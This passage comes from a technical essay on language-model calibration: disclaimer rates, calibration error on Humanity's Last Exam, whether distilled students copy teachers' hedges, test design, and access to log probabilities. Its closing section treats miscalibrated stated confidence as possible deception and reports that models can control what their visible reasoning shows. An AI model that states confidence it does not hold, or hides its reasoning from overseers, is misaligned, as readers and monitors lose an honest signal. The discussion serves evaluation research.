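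The disclaimers mostly depended on the topic, so they were probably a poor guide to which answers were wrong. GPT-3.5 Turbo gave one in 80.7% of its answers on mental health and 0.3% of its answers on drug safety, and its answers about drugs were unlikely to be that much more reliable. On images, disclaimers were more common when the finding was serious, which makes a mistake more harmful but not necessarily more likely. GPT-4 Turbo gave them on 34% of all mammograms and 52% of those most suggestive of cancer.

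Models that diagnosed images more accurately tended to give fewer disclaimers, with a correlation of −0.64. This compares whole models, so it does not show that any model gave disclaimers mainly on answers it was likely to get wrong. The correlation could also arise if newer models both read images better and followed different rules about warnings. Testing whether disclaimers are calibrated would require separate disclaimer rates for right and wrong answers, which the study does not report. Sharma and colleagues leave the link with overconfidence to future work.

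### Stated confidence on a very hard exam

*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) provides a longer series of confidence figures. The exam has 2,500 questions by nearly 1,000 specialists, in subjects from mathematics to the humanities. Each model writes an answer and a confidence estimate. For Scale Labs' public leaderboard, also called *Humanity's Last Exam*, another model extracts the answer, checks it against the key and records the stated confidence.

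The leaderboard uses a root-mean-square version of calibration error. As *AssertBench* (2025) describes the calculation, software sorts the answers by confidence and divides them into bins of equal size. *TCSAlgBench* (2026), which applies the same measure to mathematical proofs, gives the formula:

$$\mathrm{RMSCE} = \sqrt{\sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{|B_k|}{N}\,\bigl(\mathrm{acc}(B_k) - \mathrm{conf}(B_k)\bigr)^2}$$

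Squaring the gaps gives large ones more weight than they have in ECE.

In late November 2026, the lowest-scoring model on the leaderboard, GPT-4o, had an accuracy of 2.72% and a calibration error of 89. The top model had an accuracy of 54.80% and an error of 39. Calibration error can fall because a model gets more answers right while stating the same confidence, so the lower error doesn't necessarily mean that newer models express more doubt.

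The two published numbers limit how high the average stated confidence can be. Mean confidence minus accuracy is the average gap over the bins, and an average is never larger than the corresponding root mean square. Therefore

$$\text{mean confidence} \le \text{accuracy} + \mathrm{RMSCE}$$

Adding accuracy and error gives about 92% for GPT-4o (2.72 + 89), about 94% for the top model, and about 67% for the second-place model (46.50 + 20).

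These are upper bounds, and a model reaches its bound only if the gap is the same in every bin. If the top model were overconfident by 10 points on half its answers and by 54 points on the other half, its error would still be about 39, but its average gap would be 32 points and its mean confidence 87%.

A lower limit on mean confidence requires assuming that the model is not underconfident in any bin. Each gap then lies between 0 and 1, so it is at least as large as its square, and the average gap is at least $\mathrm{RMSCE}^2$. For GPT-4o, $0.89^2$ is 0.79, which puts its mean confidence between about 82% and 92%. The top model's mean confidence is between 70% and 94%, so it may have expressed much more doubt than GPT-4o or slightly less. The second-placed model's is between 51% and 67%, so it expressed more doubt than GPT-4o.

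Even an error of 20 does not show that the stated numbers separate right answers from wrong ones, because the same model would have about the same error if it wrote 66.5% after every answer. Calibration error also does not measure how often a model makes things up. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) point out in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* that a model could be wrong every time and still have zero calibration error if it gave every answer 0% confidence.

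### Three makers across several releases

The leaderboard figures are more useful when they track one maker's models over time. Phan and colleagues name the oldest models and their scores, and Wikipedia's *Humanity's Last Exam* lists several newer ones as of May 2026. An earlier version, from February, adds Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5 Pro. Three more models can be identified from published accuracy figures. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2026), an online article, gives 21.6% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the University of Sydney's *AI is failing Humanity's Last Exam* (2026) gives 25.3% for GPT-5. The Aggregate Digest (2026) puts Gemini 3 Pro Preview 6.8 points behind GPT-5.4 Pro. None of these sources names the models now in first and second place.

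The last column of the table shows the results of applying the two limits on mean confidence. Its lower figures are based on the assumption that no bin is underconfident, which is very likely true for the oldest models but less certain for the newest.

| Model | Accuracy | Calibration error | Possible mean stated confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 2.7% | 89 | 82–92% |
| o1 | 8.0% | 83 | 77–91% |
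| GPT-5 | 25.3% | 50 | 50–75% |
| GPT-5 Pro | 31.6% | 49 | 56–81% |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | 44.3% | 38 | 59–82% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 4.6% | 88 | 82–93% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 6.6% | 82 | 74–89% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 21.6% | 72 | 73–94% |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 37.5% | 57 | 70–95% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46.4% | 51 | 72–97% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 4.1% | 84 | 75–88% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (Thinking) | 34.4% | 46 | 56–80% |
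| Claude Opus 4.7 | 36.2% | 47 | 58–83% |

Calibration error fell with each OpenAI model listed. GPT-5's range for average stated confidence lies entirely below GPT-4o's, so average confidence fell between them. The change after GPT-5 is less clear, because calibration error dropped by another 12 points from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4 Pro while accuracy rose by 19. The figures would fit an average confidence of 70% for GPT-5 and 75% for GPT-5.4 Pro, in which case the newer model was better calibrated but expressed less doubt.

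Google's calibration error fell from 88 to 51, but the results for all five of its models are consistent with a constant average confidence of 88%, so better answers alone could explain the entire improvement. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview is almost as accurate as the second-placed model (46.44% compared with 46.50%), but its error is 51 and the other model's is 20, so greater accuracy does not by itself bring stated confidence down to a suitable level.

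The error rose by one point from Claude Opus 4.6 to Claude Opus 4.7, even though accuracy improved. This change is too small to interpret, because the error listed for Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview also rose by one point under the same model name, from 50 in February to 51 in May. Its listed accuracy rose from 45.90% to 46.44% over the same period.

Across all makers taken together, stated confidence has not fallen steadily. In August 2025, Scale AI's leaderboard for *Humanity's Last Exam* already included two models with about 20% accuracy and calibration errors of 34 and 39, so their average confidence was at most 54% and 58%. GPT-5, then the most accurate model listed, had an error of 50. Of the models added since then with a published calibration error, only the one now in second place has an error below 34.

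### What else changes between releases

The choice of questions probably inflated the calibration errors of the earliest models. Scale Labs explains that a submitted question reached human reviewers only if several leading models failed to answer it correctly, or if they did no better than chance on a multiple-choice version. About 13,000 of more than 70,000 submissions passed. Selecting questions that a model got wrong makes even a calibrated model look overconfident. Suppose a model answers 100 questions with 70% confidence and gets 30 wrong, as a calibrated model should. On an exam of only those 30 questions, its accuracy would be zero and its calibration error 70 percentage points. The selection did not use later models, so their calibration errors would tend to be lower even if they stated confidence in the same way.

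*Mistakes in the answer key* have a similar effect, since a model that confidently gives the right answer looks overconfident when the key is wrong. *HLE-Verified* (2026) reports results before and after corrections to the exam. On the corrected questions, GPT-5.2's calibration error dropped from 63 to 28 and Grok-4.1's from 83 to 47. Over the whole exam, the corrections lowered the calibration errors of GPT-5.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 and Grok-4.1 by 9 or 10 points, which is close to the 12-point difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 Pro.

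Prompts and reasoning length also differ between entries. Scale Labs asks for a confidence estimate in the system prompt, or in the user's message if the model does not allow this. It sets the sampling temperature to zero only where the developer permits it. Newer entries may also run at a high reasoning setting that older models did not have. Written reasoning can raise accuracy, and it can also shift confidence, as it did in the base models in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*. A change between two entries may therefore come from the settings as well as the training.

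*Product policy* can change what a model writes without changing how sure it is. A developer can tell a model to include disclaimers in its answers on medical topics, or to leave them out and put a permanent notice on the web page instead. Sharma and colleagues accessed the models through programming interfaces, so they would not have seen such a notice. They acknowledge that they cannot attribute the decline in disclaimers to particular updates without knowing how developers build these safety features.

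Refusals raise a related problem for exam scores. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems* reports that Claude Fable 5 refused 9% of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, and that its ranking depended on whether testers counted these as failures or let an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answer them instead. A single calibration error would mix the confidence of two models if it included the substituted answers, and would cover only the questions Fable 5 answered if it left them out. The second-placed model on Scale's leaderboard may also have some answers missing. Its margin of error is 2.00 points, which implies about 2,400 scored questions, while Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's margin of 1.96 points matches the full 2,500.

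### Missing figures for token confidence

Researchers would need both stated confidence and token probabilities from each generation, on the same questions, to find out whether the two have diverged in released models. OpenAI's GPT-4 report covered option probabilities before and after post-training, but for only one model. Its questions also came from a much easier test than Humanity's Last Exam, so its figures cannot supply the token probabilities missing from the Humanity's Last Exam series.

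Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense found that developers' own documents are little help, and independent testers are also publishing fewer figures for stated confidence. Scale's leaderboard gives no calibration error for Sonnet 5.5, one of its newest entries, and the Scale Labs overview shows only accuracy for the leading models on Diamond, a newer version of the exam. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam* also ranks newer models by accuracy. Without the calibration error, even the loose limits on average stated confidence cannot be calculated.

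### Why release order cannot show copying

A model's name shows its place in a product line, not what its developers trained it on. GPT-5 came after GPT-4o, but that does not show whether it was trained on GPT-4o's answers, on those of an unreleased model, or on neither. A model may also have learned from other companies' models, whose text is common on the web. DeepSeek described the teacher models behind DeepSeek-V4 in unusual detail.

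A model trained on its predecessor's answers would tend to keep their common phrases, so such training would not easily explain the fall in disclaimers. Gemini 1.5 Flash gave a disclaimer in 99% of its answers about test results, and Gemini 2.0 Flash gave none. If the newer model did learn from the older one's answers, something else must have removed the disclaimers. Its developers could have filtered them out of the training text, penalised them in post-training or told the model not to write them.

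Google's exam results are easier to reconcile with copying. If each model had copied the previous one's tendency to state about 88% confidence, calibration error would have fallen as accuracy rose, much as it did. But the same would have happened if Google had trained each model separately with a reward that favoured confident answers.

Only a controlled comparison could distinguish the two explanations. A developer would have to train two models from the same starting point, on the same questions and with the same post-training, but include an earlier model's answers in only one model's training text. Successive releases differ in all of these respects, and usually in size and reasoning length too.

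## Checking honesty in a family of distilled models

A developer who distils one model into another knows which model learned from the other, something outsiders can rarely establish about released models. The developer can therefore check directly whether the student's expressions of doubt match its own mistakes. Testing the teacher thoroughly and confirming that the student hedges on the same questions does not show that the student's hedges are equally reliable, because the student can learn where to hedge from the teacher's text, regardless of which questions it can answer correctly.

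### What matching hedges can show

The invented example below sorts 600 questions by which model can answer them. The teacher hedges on exactly the 180 questions it cannot answer. One student copies those hedges, while another hedges on the questions it cannot answer itself.

| Who can answer | Questions | Hedges, copying student | Hedges, self-assessing student |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both models | 270 | 0 | 0 |
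| Only the teacher | 150 | 0 | 150 |
| Only the student | 30 | 30 | 0 |
| Neither model | 150 | 150 | 150 |

The copying student makes the same choice as the teacher about whether to hedge on each of the 600 questions, while the self-assessing student matches the teacher on only 420. When two models differ in which questions they can answer correctly, near-perfect agreement about when to hedge is a warning sign that one is copying the other.

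The copying student would even pass a simple test of whether it hedges more often on its wrong answers than on its right ones. It hedges on half of its 300 wrong answers and a tenth of its 300 right ones, because it and the teacher get many of the same questions wrong. The students differ far more clearly on the 150 questions that only the teacher can answer, where the copying student hedges on none and the self-assessing student hedges on all.

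If the student knows almost exactly what the teacher knows, hedges copied from the teacher serve readers nearly as well as hedges based on the student's own uncertainty. Otherwise, matching wording shows only that the student has learned the teacher's habits. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense point out that a test of stated confidence does not separate whether a model internally registers its uncertainty from whether it puts that uncertainty accurately into words. A distilled student's words can look right even if it does not internally register its uncertainty.

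### The calibration-transfer gap

*Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* defines this problem formally for models that carry out tasks in many steps. An estimator $\hat{R}$ reads the history $h_t$ of a task up to step $t$ and predicts the chance that the whole task will succeed. The estimator is calibrated on the teacher's runs. The *calibration-transfer gap* is its largest calibration error, over all confidence levels $c$, on runs $\tau$ by the student $\pi_S$:

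$$\Delta(\pi_S) = \sup_c \left|\,\mathbb{E}_{\tau \sim \pi_S}\bigl[Y \mid \hat{R}(h_t) = c\bigr] - c\,\right|$$

Here $Y$ is 1 if the run succeeds and 0 if it fails. When the estimator gives a 90% chance of success, the teacher succeeds 90% of the time. If the student succeeds only 65% of the time in those cases, and the error is smaller at every other confidence level, the gap is 0.25. A hedge the student copies from the teacher has the same weakness, because it applies the teacher's record to the student's answers.

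The gap can grow for two reasons. A weaker student fails in situations that the teacher would handle, and it also gets into situations that the teacher seldom meets. If the student has a 2% chance of leaving the teacher's course at each step, about a third of its runs will have done so by step 20. On-policy distillation might help because it trains the student on situations it creates itself, but the survey found no test of whether it narrows the gap. None of the 120 papers in the survey's core collection measured how well predictions of overall success were calibrated on a student's own runs.

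In the survey's experiments, combining results from all the steps of a task hid overconfidence that appeared only in the late steps. The experiments did not compare teacher and student agents, but they suggest that a test of distilled agents should report early and late steps separately.

### A test to repeat at every generation

For single answers, a developer can measure the problem with ordinary question sets. The procedure has six steps.

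1. Fix the questions and the protocol before testing any model. Every generation gets the same prompts, reasoning setting and grading rule, because a change of prompt can reverse which signal looks better. Some topics should lie outside the student's confidence training.

2. Find out what each model can answer. The teacher and student attempt every question several times, and the evaluator sorts the questions into the four groups above. These attempts don't count towards the scores, which avoids the kind of selection effect that probably inflated early calibration errors on Humanity's Last Exam.

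3. Record all four signals for a fresh answer. Token confidence comes from the prompt that produced the answer, and stated confidence from the reply. A separate model rates the hedging words, and 20 more replies to the same question give the sampling consistency.

4. Score each model against its own accuracy, which in the example is 70% for the teacher and 50% for the student.

5. Report calibration and discrimination separately for the numerical signals, and give the hedging rates on wrong and right answers.

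6. Report the questions that only the teacher can answer as a separate group. The student's success rate there is near zero, so its confidence should be low too. AUROC is of little use in this group because there are hardly any right answers to compare with the wrong ones.

Two studies of whether models' wording matches their own uncertainty help with the third step. Liu, Yona and colleagues (2025), in *MetaFaith*, also took 20 extra replies per question but note that 10 are generally enough. Their judge model's ratings correlated at 0.67 with people's ratings of the same hedging phrases, which is useful but far from perfect, so the same judge should rate every generation.

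Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024), in *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, measured consistency by counting contradictions. If a model gives Barack Obama's birthplace as "Honolulu" in some replies and "Hawaii" in others, a strict grouping by meaning treats these as different answers and so falsely suggests doubt, although both can be true. Counting contradictions avoids this error. Refusals need a separate count because they contain no answer to grade. Asking models to express uncertainty raised the refusal rate in this study from 1% to 10%.

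### How many questions are enough?

With 600 questions and accuracy near 50%, the standard error of accuracy is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{600}} \approx 0.020$$

or about 2 points. If confidence drifts 5 points away from accuracy, the change is about two and a half standard errors, so the test can detect it. A drift of 2 points is only one standard error and looks like chance. Detection is never guaranteed: at the usual 5% significance level, the test would flag a true drift of 5 points about seven times in ten and one of 2 points about one time in six. Making a 2-point drift equal to two standard errors would take 2,500 questions.

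These figures are for comparing one model's accuracy with a fixed value. Comparing two generations on different sets of 600 questions raises the standard error to 2.9 points, so even a 5-point difference could be due to chance. Using the same 600 questions for both reduces the standard error to 1.8 points if the models are equally accurate and exactly one of them is right on a fifth of the questions.

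ECE needs an extra check because it adds up the absolute gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, so chance errors don't cancel. With ten equal bins spread over the whole confidence scale, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.04 on 600 questions and about 0.08 on 150. For agents, *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* recommends simulating a perfectly calibrated predictor with the same bins to see how much apparent error comes from chance. The average signed gap is more reliable in small groups.

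### Four possible results

A signal holds if it ranks the student's answers clearly better than chance and its calibration error is no larger than sampling noise can explain. In the table, "words" means stated confidence and hedges, and "probabilities" means token confidence.

| Result | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Both signals hold | The student learned the teacher's knowledge along with its wording, or its confidence targets came from its own results | No repair needed; test unfamiliar topics and repeat the test on the next generation |
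| Only the words fail | The teacher knew more or had the solution in its prompt, or training rewarded confident phrasing | Replace copied confidence with the student's own success rate, as CaOPD does; use token confidence in the meantime |
| Only the probabilities fail | Repeated passes or truncated samples sharpened them, or written reasoning settled the answer before its final tokens | Refit the temperature if the ranking is intact; use sampling consistency for reasoning models; otherwise train on labelled right and wrong answers |
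| Both fail | The student repeats its mistakes as surely as its right answers, or training damaged both signals | Use a probe to look for information in the activations and retrain on checked answers; have another model or a person check answers in the meantime |

Damani and colleagues' models trained with ordinary reinforcement learning illustrate two of these rows. On HotpotQA only their stated confidence failed to rank answers, and on mathematics their token probabilities failed too. These models were not distilled, however. Nobody has published both measurements for the same distilled student, so the causes in the table are inferences from studies that measured only one of the two signals.

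The remedy also depends on whether the developer will train a successor on the student's sampled answers. Those answers reflect the student's token probabilities, so if the probabilities have become too sharp, the successor could inherit the fault. Readers may not notice the fault if the student's stated confidence is calibrated. Label-free recalibration suits only a student that is about as accurate as its teacher.

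### Which providers return token probabilities

Developers can read token probabilities from their own models, and anyone can compute them for a model with downloadable weights. Outside evaluators of commercial models can use only the token probabilities that the provider's interface returns, usually as logarithms (*log probabilities*).

In late November 2026, OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* told developers to remove requests for log probabilities unless they turned reasoning off. Developers can do this with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra or GPT-6.1 Sol, so evaluators cannot get token probabilities from those two. The probabilities from the other three come from the model without reasoning, which may behave differently from the version people use. Access to the previous generation was unreliable. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer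 forum, users got the chosen token's probability from GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4, but several of these models returned errors when asked for two or more alternatives.

Google has stopped providing log probabilities for its newer Gemini models. Dong (2025), in *Unlock Gemini's reasoning*, announced the feature for Gemini on Vertex AI, Google's cloud platform, in July 2025. Users in the forum thread *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?* later found that it had stopped working for preview versions of Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3.1 Pro. J_Kvt, in *Missing logprobs support in the newest Gemini models*, asked whether this was a bug, and a reply on Google's forum said that the 3.X models intentionally no longer return log probabilities. J_Kvt could still get them from Gemini 2.5 Flash.

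Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* lists the log probability setting as "ignored" for Claude models reached through OpenAI's software library. Most unsupported settings produce no error, so an evaluator has to inspect the reply to notice that the probabilities are missing. The interface also returns only one answer per request, so collecting one answer and 20 extra samples for each of 600 questions takes 12,600 requests.

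Sampling consistency can replace token confidence for ranking short answers by risk, checking whether a new model generation repeats itself more, and detecting uncertainty that token confidence misses when a model reasons before it answers. It is much less precise when an answer's probability is near 1. An answer with a probability of 0.95 appears in all 20 samples 36% of the time, so the test often cannot distinguish it from an answer at 0.999. This limitation matters because standard self-training made the most confident answers less reliable in Sumit and colleagues' experiment.

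If a provider withholds token probabilities, an evaluator cannot refit a temperature to recalibrate them, but can still fit a correction curve to consistency scores. OpenAI also requires developers to remove the sampling temperature and top-p settings when reasoning is on, so they cannot choose how the model samples. Access to probabilities can end between releases, or even during one, so it is worth saving them for every generation.

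### Is a miscalibrated student dishonest?

Whether a model is honest depends on what its words should match. On one view, they should match the model's internal belief, so a sincere mistake is still honest. On another, they should match the truth, at least on average, which is what calibration measures.

Yona and colleagues developed a score for the first standard, which they call *faithfulness*. For a reply that makes $n$ claims $A_1, \dots, A_n$, it is

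$$1 - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\bigl|\mathrm{dec}(A_i) - \mathrm{conf}(A_i)\bigr|$$

The *decisiveness* of a claim, $\mathrm{dec}$, is how likely a reader would think the claim is to be true, judging only from the reply. The model's confidence, $\mathrm{conf}$, is the share of its other sampled answers that do not contradict the claim. The score is $1 - |\mathrm{dec} - \mathrm{conf}|$, which does not depend on the correct answer. If "I think it was 1961" sounds 80% sure and 12 of 20 other answers do not contradict it, the score is 1 − |0.8 − 0.6| = 0.8.

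The researchers compare models by averaging this score with equal weight on each level of confidence, so a model that always sounds certain gets 0.5. With an ordinary prompt, the five GPT and Gemini models they tested scored between 0.52 and 0.57. Asking for hedges raised the best result to 0.70, but the hedges were only weakly related to the models' confidence.

The average has a weakness similar to ECE's. If a model's confidence covers the whole scale and it makes every claim sound 50% likely, it scores 0.75, although its wording carries no information about its confidence. Liu and colleagues tested 16 models on 10 datasets, and all of them averaged lower than this, between 0.50 and 0.62, even with the best simple prompt for each dataset. A higher score could therefore come from hedging more everywhere, so a test of faithfulness also needs to measure whether the hedges vary with the model's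 confidence.

Faithfulness and calibration can require opposite wording. Yona and colleagues imagine a model that has learned false claims from conspiracy forums and has high confidence in them. Suppose it repeats one such claim in all 20 samples, but only 30% of its answers on this kind of topic are right. If it states the claim flatly, its wording is perfectly faithful but overconfident by 70 percentage points. If it writes "I think A, but I'm really not sure" and readers take this to mean 30% confidence, its wording is calibrated, but its faithfulness score falls to 0.3.

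Through distillation, a student model can absorb its teacher's confident mistake. If it then states the mistake without hedging, it reports its own confidence accurately but still misleads readers. A student can also learn to copy a hedge onto an answer it gives every time, which may give readers a suitable warning but misreports the student's own confidence.

Liu and colleagues found that faithfulness and calibration were at most moderately related. In GPT-4o-Mini and three 8-billion-parameter Tulu 3 models, wording was more faithful on datasets where the model's confidence matched the truth less well, with correlations of 0.43 to 0.58 between faithfulness and ECE. They also report that two methods meant to improve calibration lowered faithfulness scores from 0.51–0.62 to 0.10–0.29. This result is harder to interpret because the methods may have changed how confidence was measured more than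 how the models wrote. If confidence were spread evenly across the whole scale, the lowest possible score would be 0.25, so most of the lower scores require confidence estimates that cluster near one end.

Yona and colleagues argue for faithfulness partly because calibration can require an ability that a model lacks. If the model cannot tell its right answers from its wrong ones, its only calibrated policy is to hedge equally on all of them, which doesn't help readers decide which to check. But faithfulness depends on what counts as the model's belief. In Cacioli's test of Gemma, a probe on the activations separated right answers from wrong ones better than the token probabilities did. A model might give the same answer in every sample while its activations contain some sign that the answer is wrong. Stating that answer without hedging would then be faithful to the model's samples but not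 to its activations.

R-tuning, a training method described in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, offers a standard between the two. It sorts training questions by whether the model itself answers them correctly, then trains the model to add "sure" or "unsure" accordingly. The survey describes this as honesty relative to the model's own knowledge boundary. The standard suits distilled models well because it judges the student by what the student knows, rather than by the teacher's knowledge or a general idea of how hard a question is.

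Calibration is the more useful standard for readers, since a sincere error can do as much harm as a concealed one. For an evaluator looking for deception, the most relevant result in the table is the one where only the stated confidence is miscalibrated, because the student's probabilities contain doubt that its text leaves out. This is not evidence of intent, since a student may write "certain" only because its teacher's text did. A stronger sign would be wording that changes with the student's incentives, such as higher stated confidence when a high number earns a reward but the chance of being right is the same. Reading the student's reasoning may not settle the question, since the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models have become better at controlling what their visible reasoning shows when asked to do so.
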